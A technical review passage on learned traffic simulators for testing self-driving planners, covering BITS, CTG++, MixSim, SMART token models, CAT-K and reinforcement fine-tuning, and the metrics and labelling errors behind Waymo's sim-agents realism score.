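Most of the failures in the last row of the table are overlaps between imprecisely labelled boxes, not real crashes. This is why nearly a fifth of real cars in Palo Alto appear to crash or leave the road within 20 seconds. Software labelled the Lyft recordings, while people labelled nuScenes by hand. Suo and colleagues had ignored small overlaps in TrafficSim's results because of imprecise labels. The recorded rates are therefore not a standard for how often a simulated car should fail, and BITS's lower rate does not show that it drives more safely than people.

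### Does the filter remove human error?

Real drivers misjudge gaps and look away from the road, and a self-driving car's planner has to cope with them. A filter that rejects simulated drivers' plans when they lead to a crash might remove the mistakes that the planner should be tested on.

The crashes that the filter removes are mainly the model's own errors, which would otherwise spoil the test. The recordings contain hardly any real collisions, so unfiltered BITS can't be copying human mistakes when it fails for 15% to 25% of cars in 20 seconds.

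The collision cost shrinks as the gap between vehicles grows but never reaches zero. Among harmless plans that stay on the road, the filter therefore picks the one that keeps furthest from other vehicles, even if that plan is unusual. Close calls, such as a driver squeezing into a tight gap, will seldom occur if any of the 50 samples leaves more room.

The published results are consistent with this but do not prove it. Adding the filter increased cars' average distance from their recorded positions from 7.78 m to 11.21 m on Lyft and from 6.70 m to 8.39 m on nuScenes. Xu and colleagues warn that this measure penalises reasonable alternatives, such as turning left instead of going straight. The mix of speeds stayed about as close to the recordings as before, so the filter does not seem to make cars crawl. None of the paper's measures covers following distance or the gaps drivers accept, where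 excessive caution would show.

The filter's two costs also leave out traffic lights, and so does the evaluation. The map layers for nuScenes don't include lights, so a BITS car trained on that dataset has only other vehicles as a clue to whether its light is red.

A tester can change the costs without retraining anything, even to reward collisions. *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2023) tried this by replacing BITS's costs with the request that one vehicle should collide with another. BITS's violation score was 0.660, where zero means full compliance. It probably fell short because all its samples imitate drivers who were trying not to crash, so the filter had few collisions to choose from.

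### From choosing samples to steering them

CTG++, the model that Zhong and colleagues proposed, scored zero on the same request. It belongs to a line of diffusion models that people who had worked on BITS helped develop. The first, CTG, appeared in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022), which three of BITS's four authors co-wrote. CTG has no goal map. Over 100 steps, it turns noise into accelerations and turning rates, from which a unicycle model computes the positions.

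A user writes a rule as a formula that measures how well a path obeys it, and this formula guides every step. CTG generates several paths in this way and keeps the best, much as BITS does. Zhong and colleagues tested the two parts separately with a rule that cars should obey a speed limit:

| Version of CTG | Speed-limit violation |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 1.380 |
| Choosing the best sample | 1.327 |
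| Guidance at each step | 0.039 |
| Both | 0.019 |

Choosing among finished samples hardly helped, because few of them obeyed the rule. Guidance changes the samples themselves, so it can produce driving that the model would rarely produce on its own.

In the same paper, BITS failed for 25% to 33% of cars when various single rules replaced its costs. The failure rate was 31% even when the rule was to avoid collisions, while Xu and colleagues had measured only 14.72% on nuScenes with no filter. The two tests must differ in something besides the filter, so the higher rates don't confirm that BITS relies heavily on its original one.

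CTG generates each car's path separately, so a following car's path may not account for the car ahead slowing down. CTG++ generates all the cars' paths together. It also lets the user describe a scene in plain English, which the language model GPT-4 turns into the formula that guides the traffic. This takes about a minute per scene, and the program does not check whether the formula matches the user's request. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Yuxiao Chen from the BITS team, also combines joint generation with user control.

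### Routes without a deadline: MixSim

A BITS goal specifies both a place and a time. A car that should be 20 m ahead in 2 seconds has to average 10 m/s, and if another car cuts in, it must either abandon the goal or drive too close. BITS avoids this problem by choosing a goal again every half second, but that doesn't help a tester who wants a particular car to take the next exit.

In MixSim, Suo and colleagues build each car's route from connected lane segments, without specifying when the car should reach them. A car can brake, wait or move over slightly and still be on its route. To replay a recorded scene, MixSim infers each car's most likely route from its recorded positions. To create a variation, it samples a new route one segment at a time from a learned distribution, or uses one the tester supplies.

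Suo and colleagues compared routes with two alternatives on Argoverse 2. They trained all three models on their own rollouts.

| Information about the recorded future | Collisions | Off-road | Error after 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21% | 1.81% | 5.84 m |
| Exact path, with learned speed | 1.41% | 4.25% | 6.47 m |
| Route | 1.07% | 1.29% | 5.04 m |

Giving the simulated cars routes worked slightly better than giving them no information about the future, but tying them to their exact paths worked worse than either. Suo and colleagues explain that a car on a fixed path cannot swerve or edge aside. The comparison favours MixSim because its cars knew where the real ones went.

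MixSim's stronger result is its control over where cars go. On simulated highways, Suo and colleagues gave cars new routes and measured the average distance between the requested route and the one driven, which was 0.07 for MixSim and 1.39 for a model without route input. A search for crashes also has much less to adjust when it changes routes instead of STRIVE's latents. With at most 75 attempts per scene, a search over one car's route made the planner crash in 26.5% of cases. Editing the car's path directly caused a crash in 43.7%, but the car then accelerated and steered much less like a real driver would. Routes don't control speed, which Suo and colleagues list as future work.

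### Layers and goals in 2026

*Hi-FLoop* (Fan and Han, 2026) plans at three levels: a goal 8 seconds away, a 2-second plan for dealing with other road users, and 1 second of detailed motion. Like BITS, the model drives for half a second before it plans again. Unlike BITS, which starts afresh each time, it begins by choosing one of eight possible futures for the whole scene, called Worlds. Every road user keeps to that World for the full 8 seconds while adjusting the details.

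This should stop drivers from changing their minds or following incompatible plans, but it also makes the recorded future harder to match. The average error was 2.05 m when one World had to fit all road users, and 0.88 m when the best World was chosen separately for each. A best-of-several score can therefore improve greatly by combining incompatible futures.

*Beyond Self-Play* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for the upper level, which decides how cars interact, and a separate module for continuous motion. In simulated city traffic, its cars collided less often than cars driven by rule-based and predictive models. The paper does not yet ground the upper level in recordings of real driving, which it leaves to future work, so the cars' decisions may not resemble those of human drivers.

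A goal can also be an optional input to a model that already drives without one. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune SMART, a model that predicts motion tokens. It marked the piece of map nearest to each road user's goal and rewarded the model when the road user passed within 2 m of it. The share of missed goals fell from 16.6% to 9.2%, while the realism score fell only from 0.7830 to 0.7819. Adding the goal's coordinates to the input instead worked less well, with 10.5% of goals missed and a realism score of 0.7776.

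Those goals were where the road users ended up in the recordings, and the original model reached most of them without being given them. Ahmadi and colleagues also tried goals that called for a different manoeuvre, and report that the fine-tuned models again did better than the original. The reward affects how the cars drive. When it required them to finish at the goal instead of passing it, they missed 13.4% of the goals.

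## Imitating the next move: from behaviour cloning to token models

SMART, the model that Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned to reach goals, normally runs without a goal, a route or a latent. Every half second, for each road user, it assigns a probability to each of about 2,000 short movements, draws one and carries it out. The argument for this design is that intention and style show in how people move, so a model that predicts each next movement with the right probabilities should turn, wait and overtake about as often as real drivers do. Engineers can improve it by adding recordings and enlarging the network.

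### SimNet: one movement and one future

SimNet, the 2021 model from Lyft, is plain behaviour cloning on 1,000 hours of driving. For each road user, it draws a bird's-eye image of the surroundings and passes it through a standard image network, ResNet-50. The network outputs two numbers, a steering angle and a speed, which determine the next position. Once everyone has moved, the program draws new images and repeats. Bergamini and colleagues write one step as

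$$p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = \prod_{k} p(z_t^k \mid s_{t-1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the whole scene at step $t$ and $z_t^k$ is the state of road user $k$. Everyone moves independently, but each takes account of where the others were a moment ago.

The formula allows many futures, but the network outputs a single steering angle and speed instead of a distribution, so every rollout with the same planner and starting scene is identical. Regression also pulls the output towards the average of the possible movements, as in the earlier junction example. Variety has to come from the starting scene, which SimNet can generate with a second network that places cars on an empty map.

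Training on more data reduced the error, but each tenfold increase helped less. After 5 seconds, the displacement error was 4.28 m for a model trained on 10 hours of data, 3.19 m for 100 hours and 2.99 m for 1,000 hours. The first increase cut the error by a quarter and the second by only 6%. Part of the remaining error probably arises because the model predicts only one future, and it can't learn from any amount of data which way a particular driver will turn. The model did learn to react to other cars, and when Bergamini and colleagues put a stationary car in front of a moving one, the moving car avoided it in 97% of scenes.

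### Turning a path into tokens

*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two numbers with a choice from a list. Wu and colleagues cut recorded paths into half-second pieces and use clustering to pick a representative set of these pieces, called motion tokens. The published vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, according to *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024).

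A recorded path rarely matches the tokens exactly, so rounding errors could add up. Suppose a car covers 5.2 m every half second, and the nearest tokens are 5.0 m and 5.5 m long. Rounding each half-second piece separately gives 5.0 m three times, which leaves the car 0.6 m behind after 1.5 seconds. SMART instead measures each piece from where the previous token ended. The first piece still rounds to 5.0 m, but the second is then 5.4 m long and rounds to 5.5 m. The third is 5.1 m long and rounds to 5.0 m, which leaves the car 0.1 m behind.

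SMART also cuts the map into tokens, each a stretch of road no longer than 5 m, and trains its map network to predict which stretch comes next. This helps the model on unfamiliar maps. A version trained only on nuPlan scored 0.7210 for realism on Waymo's 2024 test, compared with 0.7591 for the same design trained on Waymo's own data. (The realism score rates 32 rollouts of a scene by how probable they make the recorded driving. Waymo has changed the formula several times, so scores are comparable only within an experiment.)

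The motion network is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most language models. A single stack of layers reads the tokens so far and predicts the next one, with no separate network for the past. Each block of layers applies attention three times, first to the road user's own earlier tokens, then to the road and then to other road users, both within 50 m. The model can store and reuse its results for earlier tokens, so a step takes less than 10 milliseconds on average, compared with about 400 for SimNet.

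### Choosing one token

Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 10 m/s. The network gives every token a raw score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The table lists made-up scores for four tokens and leaves out the rest of the vocabulary as negligible.

| Movement in the next half second | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m straight ahead | 2.0 | 54.1% |
| 4.5 m, bending right | 1.5 | 32.8% |
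| 3.5 m straight ahead, braking | 0.5 | 12.1% |
| 4 m, bending sharply right | −2.0 | 1.0% |

In simulation, the model draws a random number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.70 falls between 0.541 and 0.869, so the car bends right. Half a second later, the network's input includes the start of the turn, so it gives further turning a high probability. SMART can work without a latent variable because the car's past motion already shows which way it is turning.

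Training minimises the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_{t+1} \mid \text{past tokens, map}).$$

If the recorded driver bent right, the loss is $-\log 0.328 = 1.11$. The slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is that token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the recorded token. A training step therefore raises the score for "bending right" in proportion to 0.672 and lowers the score for "straight ahead" in proportion to 0.541. Like BITS's goal map, the distribution can assign high probability to two manoeuvres without doing so for a path between them.

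### Where the variety goes

All of the variety in SMART's rollouts comes from these draws. An 8-second rollout takes 16 draws per road user, and an unlikely early draw can change how the other road users react.

Most token models also use top-K sampling, which draws only from the $K$ most probable tokens, because a single very odd movement can ruin a rollout. In the example, $K = 2$ would raise "straight ahead" to 62% and "bending right" to 38%, and the car would never brake. Zhang and colleagues found that too small a $K$ lowers the realism score. They chose $K = 48$ for their challenge entry, which still excludes about 2,000 tokens at every step.

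Ahmadi and colleagues give examples where SMART's traffic keeps to one pattern. At a red light, the ego vehicle always stopped and never turned right, although a right turn was possible. At a stop sign it always turned right, and in a car park it never moved. After goal training, the same model could produce the alternatives on request. Some of this may be faithful imitation. If one driver in a hundred makes a manoeuvre, even a perfect model would show it at least once in only 28% of sets of 32 rollouts. But a tester looking for unusual behaviour has to run many rollouts or request it.

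### Noise and scale

Cross-entropy training is still behaviour cloning, in which the model sees only recorded situations. Wu and colleagues try to prepare the model for its own mistakes by sometimes replacing the best-matching token with a similar one. The next token then starts from this slightly wrong position, so the training data include cars that are a little off course.

The noise improves transfer from nuPlan to Waymo, but not results on Waymo itself. When Zhang and colleagues used it to train a finished SMART model further, the realism score fell from 0.7581 to 0.7556. They argue that random noise does not depend on the model's behaviour, so the model trains on many errors it would never make and misses some that it would.

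Scale has a mixed record too. Wu and colleagues trained models with 1 million to 101 million parameters on a billion motion tokens from several datasets. The test loss $L$ fell steadily with the number of parameters $N$:

$$\log L = -0.157 \log N + 1.52.$$

Each tenfold increase in size therefore lowers the loss by about 30%. By this formula, a model with 101 million parameters should have a loss about a third lower than one with 7 million. On Waymo's 2024 test, however, the larger model scored 0.7614 for realism and the smaller one 0.7591. One likely reason for the small gain is that the loss measures predictions from recorded situations, while the realism score measures how the model drives in situations created by its own earlier moves.

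### Practising without leaving the recording

Letting the model drive during training and teaching it to return to the recorded path is one remedy, but, as with TrafficSim, this wrongly corrects the model when it has made a different but reasonable choice. TrafficSim's solution needs an encoder, which SMART lacks, so Zhang and colleagues use the recording to select among the model's own likely moves.

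They call the method "closest among top-K", or CAT-K. At each step, it takes the $K$ tokens that the model considers most likely and carries out the one that ends nearest to the recorded next position $\hat s_{t+1}$:

$$c_t = \arg\min_{c \,\in\, \text{top-}K} d\big(f(s_t, x_c),\, \hat s_{t+1}\big).$$

Here $f(s_t, x_c)$ is the position reached by making movement $x_c$ from position $s_t$, and $d$ is the distance. The training target is the token from the whole vocabulary that brings the car closest to the recording, and the loss is again cross-entropy.

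Suppose the recorded driver in the example bent sharply right, a movement to which the model gave a probability of 1%. Behaviour cloning would place the car there, while free sampling would send it straight on more than half the time. With $K = 2$, CAT-K takes the model's two most probable movements and chooses the one closer to the recording, "bending right". This leaves the car a little wide of the recorded turn, where it could easily end up in simulation, and the target trains the model to correct the error. Since the movements in the vocabulary are fixed, no gradient flows back through them, so the training avoids the problem that Yadav and colleagues see in TrafficSim.

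Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of extra training for the same SMART model on 880 scenes. The error is that of the best of 32 rollouts.

| Extra training | Realism score | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 | 1.32 m |
| More behaviour cloning | 0.7590 | 1.30 m |
| Free sampling from the top 5 | 0.6478 | 1.88 m |
| The same, without rollouts far from the recording | 0.6860 | 1.76 m |
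| CAT-K with $K = 5$ | 0.7423 | 1.47 m |
| CAT-K with $K = 32$ | 0.7616 | 1.31 m |
| CAT-K with $K = 64$ | 0.7602 | 1.30 m |

Free sampling does serious harm, which confirms that training the model to return to the recording is often wrong. CAT-K also does harm when $K$ is too small, because the recorded manoeuvre may not be among the model's five most likely choices. When $K$ equals the size of the vocabulary, the method becomes behaviour cloning again.

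CAT-K fine-tuning accounts for only part of the improvement over the original SMART. On the official 2024 test, the fine-tuned model with 7 million parameters scored 0.7702, compared with 0.7591 for the original. But Zhang and colleagues had also rebuilt the vocabulary and retuned the training, and these changes alone raised the score to 0.7671. Fine-tuning therefore contributed 0.0031 of the 0.0111 gain. That is still more than Wu and colleagues gained by making the model 14 times larger, and fine-tuning took about 25 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

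### Using the realism score as a reward

CAT-K still teaches a car to follow one recorded path. Reinforcement learning can instead let the model drive freely and reward rollouts that score well, even if they differ from the recording. It can also train the model on a simple count of collisions, which TrafficSim had to replace with a smooth penalty.

Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, present SMART-R1, which uses the realism score $r$ as the reward. They subtract a fixed threshold to get an advantage,

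$$A = r - 0.77,$$

and make the tokens in a rollout more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A rollout that scores 0.79 gets +0.02, and one that scores 0.75 gets −0.02. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier self. Pei and colleagues place this stage between two rounds of CAT-K, because they expect reinforcement learning to make the model forget some of what it learned from recordings.

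On the official 2025 test, the base model scored 0.7814, the version with CAT-K alone 0.7846, and SMART-R1 0.7858. Pei and colleagues report no computing time. The two rounds of CAT-K make 32 passes through the data, which would take about 83 hours on eight A100s at the speed Zhang and colleagues report, and the reinforcement stage adds to that.

In a test on about 880 scenes, the method appeared to need careful tuning. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms lowered the score from 0.7734 to between 0.7611 and 0.7701, and moving the threshold by 0.01 in either direction removed the benefit. These differences are tiny, however. Ahmadi and colleagues give a standard error of 0.0003 on the full validation set of 44,097 scenes, which corresponds to about 0.002 on 880. Testing every version on the same scenes removes some of this noise, but the reinforcement stage raised the score by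 only 0.0006.

RLFTSim, Ahmadi and colleagues' method, deals with a difficulty in using this reward. The realism score belongs to a whole set of rollouts, so it does not show which ones deserve the credit. RLFTSim removes each rollout in turn and recomputes the score:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{-j} - S_{-i},$$

where $S_{-i}$ is the score of the set without rollout $i$. Suppose there are four rollouts, and the scores without each of them are 0.780, 0.776, 0.782 and 0.778, with an average of 0.779. The second rollout gets a reward of +0.003, because the set is worse without it, and the third gets −0.003. A rollout can also earn credit for a plausible manoeuvre that the others lack. Ahmadi and colleagues show that these rewards become much less noisy as the number of rollouts grows, while rewards based on scoring each rollout separately do not.

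On the full validation set, RLFTSim raised SMART's score from 0.7804 to 0.7830. In one series of tests, which used 8,800 scenes, CAT-K raised the same base model's score from 0.7769 to 0.7810 and RLFTSim raised it to 0.7818, so the two methods performed almost equally. RLFTSim's training was short, with the best results in that series coming after half a pass through the data. Ahmadi and colleagues used eight V100 graphics processors but do not report the training hours.

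RLFTSim helps more when the starting model is weak. A SMART model trained for only one pass through the data rose from 0.7507 to 0.7642. The method also works without tokens and raised a briefly trained TrafficBots V1.5 from 0.7174 to 0.7231.

### Learning by self-play, with people as a guide

Simulated drivers can also learn through self-play, without recordings of how people drive. Copies of one model share the road and learn by trial and error, with rewards for reaching a destination and penalties for crashing. Each copy has to cope with the others' reactions, which never happens when a model only imitates a log. But these rewards leave out most of what makes driving human, so the model may speed to its destination or squeeze through gaps that no person would try.

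Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *SPACER*, use a token model as a guide. Their training reward and objective are

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s), \qquad \text{maximise } J(r) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the self-play model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a SMART model fine-tuned with CAT-K, and $J$ stands for the usual reinforcement learning objective. A movement to which the guide gives a probability of 30% adds −1.2 to the reward before weighting, and one with 0.1% adds −6.9. Both models use the same 200 tokens, so the program can compare their probabilities directly. The guide reads the entire scene, while the self-play model sees only what lies within 50 m of its car and has no memory.

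Of the two guiding terms, the KL term alone would pull the model towards the guide's probabilities, while the likelihood reward is highest for the most probable choices and so sharpens those probabilities. For a single choice with equal weights on the two terms and no task reward, the best probabilities are proportional to the squares of the guide's. A 70–30 split between turning and going straight would become 84–16. The likelihood reward can therefore reduce variety, though Chang and colleagues' weights and the task reward may make the shift smaller or larger.

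| Model | Realism | Collisions | Off-road | Displacement error | Scenes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 3.8% | 5.3% | 12.7 m | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 3.6% | 5.6% | 4.1 m | 212 |
| Token model with CAT-K | 0.766 | 6% | 9% | 1.5 m | 22.5 |

The guide closed about half of the gap in realism between self-play and the token model. It hardly changed how often cars crashed or left the road, which already happened less often with self-play than with the token model. SPACeR also has only about 65,000 parameters and simulates scenes more than nine times as fast. Training took a billion simulated steps on one A100, but it requires a guide already trained on the full Waymo dataset. In these tests, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths. In a separate test that scored only pedestrians and cyclists, the guide raised realism from 0.648 to 0.729.

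### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use a much weaker guide. They train a behaviour-cloning model $\tau$ on as little as 30 minutes of driving, freeze it, and add a penalty to ordinary self-play:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi).$$

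The task reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from SPACeR's. SPACeR penalises movements that have low probability under its guide, while this penalty grows when the model gives a movement much less probability than its guide does. If people brake in a tenth of such situations, a model that never brakes receives a large penalty.

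Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covers 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. The table compares the model with Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned SMART, which learned from the whole Waymo training set.

| Measure | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human data | Fine-tuned SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |
| Tasks completed | 96.7% | 96.8% | 65.4% |
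| At-fault collisions among replayed cars | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Collisions when one model drives everyone | 1.0% | 0.2% | 6.1% |

The fine-tuned token model resembled the recordings more, but it collided more often and completed fewer tasks. Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that similarity to recorded driving does not guarantee competence. The collision figures support this conclusion, particularly the 6.1% rate when SMART controls every car, as it would in a simulator.

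The completion figures are less fair to SMART. A task counts as completed when the car reaches the place where the real driver ended up, without crashing or leaving the road. The self-play models receive that destination as an input but SMART does not, so a SMART car that turns left where the real driver went straight fails the task, however well it drives. Knowing the destination should also help the self-play models on realism, so the true gap in realism may be wider than 0.030.

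The human data mostly changed the pace of driving. Adding it raised the average time cars took to finish from 38 steps to 64. Their error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 m to 5.6 m, while their sideways error was only 2.4 m to begin with. At-fault collisions also became milder, with the share involving a change of speed above 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%.

Using more than 30 minutes of data did not raise the realism score further, and Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the guide limits it. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose from about 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some of these collisions were almost unavoidable because replayed cars cut in abruptly.

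### Does rewarding a score only teach the score?

SMART-R1 and RLFTSim train on the same score that is later used to evaluate them, so a model could raise its score by improving only what the score measures. Ahmadi and colleagues accept part of this objection. They call the score a proxy for realism and say that results may be levelling off as much because of flaws in the score as because of the quality of the simulators.

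There are small signs of such an effect. The score does not include displacement error, and in Pei and colleagues' smaller test the reinforcement stage raised the best rollout's error from 1.40 m to 1.42 m. With RLFTSim, the average error over all rollouts fell from 2.59 m to 2.55 m, while the best rollout's error rose from 1.30 m to 1.31 m. These changes are consistent with the rollouts becoming slightly more alike, but they are too small to confirm it.

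The reward also applies only to the ego vehicle and at most eight other road users, in scenes with up to 128. The improvements probably carry over to the rest because the same model controls every road user, but the reward doesn't measure how the rest behave.

However, RLFTSim reduced collisions from 5.67% to 4.53%, which a tester would want regardless of the realism score. When Ahmadi and colleagues rewarded the model only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, it collided just as rarely (4.51%) but its realism score did not rise, so the score depends on more than safe driving. SMART-R1's displacement error on the official test was 1.29 m, slightly lower than the 1.31 m with CAT-K alone, so the full sequence of training stages did not reduce accuracy.

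These models have also had little opportunity to exploit the score, because the KL penalty keeps them close to a model trained on recordings and RLFTSim's training is short. Ahmadi and colleagues put the highest possible score at 0.829, which they obtained by submitting the recorded paths as rollouts. RLFTSim closed only about a tenth of the gap between SMART's score and that maximum. Longer training with a weaker penalty would be a harder test of whether models exploit the score. The maximum is also an odd target, since a simulator that reached it would produce 32 copies of the same recording.

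Without human data to constrain it, self-play can produce driving unlike people's. Cornelisse and colleagues rewarded cars trained this way for reaching their destinations, and the cars did so almost every time by driving much faster than people and swerving around traffic.

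## How realism is measured

Papers on simulated traffic use "realistic" in at least three senses. In the first, simulated drivers follow the rules, so they don't collide, leave the road or run red lights. In the second, the model can reproduce what the recorded drivers did. In the third, simulated driving has the same statistics as real driving, including speeds, gaps between vehicles and mistakes.

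An unrealistic model can pass each of these tests. A model that keeps every car parked will never have one drive into anything, and log replay reproduces every recording exactly. An unrealistic model is less likely to match traffic statistics, but one whose cars drive slowly on main roads and fast through car parks could still match the overall spread of speeds in a city.

Before 2023, researchers chose their own tests. Montali and colleagues list 13 earlier ways of evaluating simulated traffic. Ten of them count collisions, but only six compare the distribution of simulated driving with that of real driving.

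### Coverage, diversity and a learned likelihood

BITS was one of the six. Xu and colleagues ran each scene five times and drew a heat map for each run of where the cars had been, on a grid of 2 m squares. Coverage is the number of squares where the heat passes a threshold. Diversity compares the heat maps $\rho_i$ of $n$ runs in pairs:

$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} W(\rho_i, \rho_j).$$

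Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the heat in one map to turn that map into the other. If a scene's only car waits at one spot in the first run and 10 m further on in the second, $W$ is 10 m.

Neither measure has a correct value to aim for. BITS reached a coverage of 1,014 on the Lyft data, compared with 327 for the recorded traffic, but the recording is a single run, and nobody knows how much ground the real drivers would have covered in five runs. Random weaving also raises both numbers, which is why Xu and colleagues count squares outside the drivable area separately. A heat map pools all cars and all moments, so two runs that are identical except that two cars have swapped places produce the same map.

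For their third measure, Xu and colleagues trained another network on recorded driving to predict where a car will be over the next 2 seconds, then measured how much probability it gave to the places where the simulated cars went. To check the measure, they added increasing random disturbance to recorded paths, and the likelihood fell smoothly. On nuScenes, BITS scored 0.276, recorded traffic 0.275 and a rebuilt TrafficSim 0.176. On Lyft, BITS scored 0.131, slightly below one other simulator (0.135) and the recordings (0.142).

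The noise test shows that this likelihood detects shaky driving, but not that it detects bad decisions, such as driving smoothly through a red light. The predictor also has much the same structure as BITS's own goal network, so it may favour BITS, and Xu and colleagues accept that the choice of model probably biases the measure. A simulator can also score well by always making the most predictable move.

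### The rules of Waymo's competition

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how much probability the simulator assigns to the recorded driving, so a simulator that never turns right scores badly whenever the real driver turned right.

Waymo's *Sim Agents* page sets out the current rules. For each scene, entrants submit 32 rollouts of 8 seconds, or 80 steps. They run their own simulators and upload only the resulting paths, at most three times in 30 days. The ego vehicle is included, but a separate model must drive it. Each agent's size stays fixed, and no new agents enter after the scene starts.

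Ideally, the score would be the probability that the simulator assigns to the whole recorded future. But many simulators can only produce samples, and 32 samples are far too few to estimate the probability of one exact set of paths for dozens of road users. Montali and colleagues therefore break driving down into simple quantities, such as speed, and use a histogram of the samples to estimate the probability of each quantity's recorded value.

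### One component by hand

Take the speed of one car, with 4 rollouts of 5 steps instead of 32 rollouts of 80 steps, and 3 histogram bins instead of the 20 that Ahmadi and colleagues describe. The simulator has produced 20 speeds. The calculation sorts them into the bins, adds 0.1 to each count so that no bin is empty, and divides by the total to get probabilities $\hat P$. It then finds the bin $k_t^*$ of each recorded speed and takes the geometric mean of those bins' probabilities:

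$$m = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \hat P(k_t^*)\Big)^{1/T}.$$

Suppose the real car drove at 5–10 m/s for three steps and at 10–15 m/s for two. The table gives the simulated counts for three simulators.

| Simulator | 0–5 m/s | 5–10 m/s | 10–15 m/s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied traffic | 2 | 12 | 6 | 0.45 |
| Exact copies of the recording | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0.51 |
| Parked cars | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

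In the first row, the two relevant bins have probabilities of 12.1/20.3 = 0.596 and 6.1/20.3 = 0.300, which gives $(0.596^3 \times 0.300^2)^{1/5} = 0.45$.

Parked cars now score badly. Even exact copies of the recordings reach only 0.51, because the histogram pools all the time steps and so gives some probability to the wrong speed at every moment. This also keeps their total score below 1. Montali and colleagues accepted this limit so that a simulated driver who brakes a second later than the real one loses no points.

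For collisions and road departures, each rollout instead gets a single yes or no for the full 8 seconds. If the recorded driver did not collide and the simulated one did in 8 of 32 rollouts, the result is about 0.75.

### Ten measures and their weights

The calculation takes a geometric mean over road users, as it does over time steps, and then a weighted average of the different measures. Pei and colleagues list the weights for the 2025 version. The last column shows the score of SMART-R1, their fine-tuned token model, on each measure.

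| Group | Measure | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed | 0.05 | 0.387 |
| Motion | Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.408 |
| Motion | Turning rate | 0.05 | 0.522 |
| Motion | Change in turning rate | 0.05 | 0.661 |
| Interaction | Collision | 0.25 | 0.971 |
| Interaction | Distance to nearest road user | 0.10 | 0.392 |
| Interaction | Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.830 |
| Map | Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.955 |
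| Map | Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.682 |
| Map | Running a red light | 0.05 | 0.982 |

The weighted total is 0.786, of which collisions and road departures supply 0.48.

The 2023 version had nine measures. Collisions and road departures counted double, so together they made up 36% of the total weight, whereas they now make up half. In 2025, Waymo added the red-light measure and restricted the time-to-collision measure to vehicles. Time to collision is how soon a road user would hit the one ahead if both kept their speed. Changes to the measures and weights can alter scores substantially. A model that keeps each road user's speed and heading constant scored 0.287 in the original paper and 0.399 in a 2026 comparison by Lu, Zhu and Wang.

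Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, but its *Challenges* page invites researchers to keep submitting to the leaderboards. Lu, Zhu and Wang, who tested CNeVA there, observe that most of the leading models predict tokens or train in closed loop, and give users no control over the driving.

### Faulty labels and the price of driving well

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the score on altered copies of recorded driving. Exact copies of recordings without any collisions or road departures scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 copies lowered the score to 0.57, while adding a collision at every step of a single copy left it near 0.82. The score reflects only whether a rollout contains a collision, not how many there are or how severe they are. This seems a minor fault for testing planners, since one false crash is usually enough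 to spoil a rollout.

Errors in the recordings are a bigger problem. In 5,000 scenes from Waymo's training data, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. The collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, because the data come from ordinary driving. Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver who copies the recorded one exactly but never collides or leaves the road. This driver got 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

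The geometric mean makes the penalty this large. Suppose a scene has eight scored road users, and a faulty label puts one of them off the road. A simulator that keeps all eight on the road in every rollout gives that label a probability of 0.1/32.2, or 0.003. The geometric mean over the eight falls to 0.48, which lowers the scene's total by 0.13.

*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a recording in which noise makes a human driver appear to hit the edge of the road. A model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning avoided the edge in every rollout and scored much lower than the same model before fine-tuning. According to the paper, the organisers had signalled that they would revise the scoring for 2025. But leaving the road still carries a quarter of the weight in the 2025 version.

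Matching the dataset's collision frequency makes sense in principle, because a simulator that avoids every collision may, like BITS's filter, remove human error. Montali and colleagues point out that distracted drivers are part of real traffic. But they concede that the dataset has few examples of rare, dangerous driving, and if most of its apparent collisions are labelling errors, matching their frequency does not make the simulated traffic more human.

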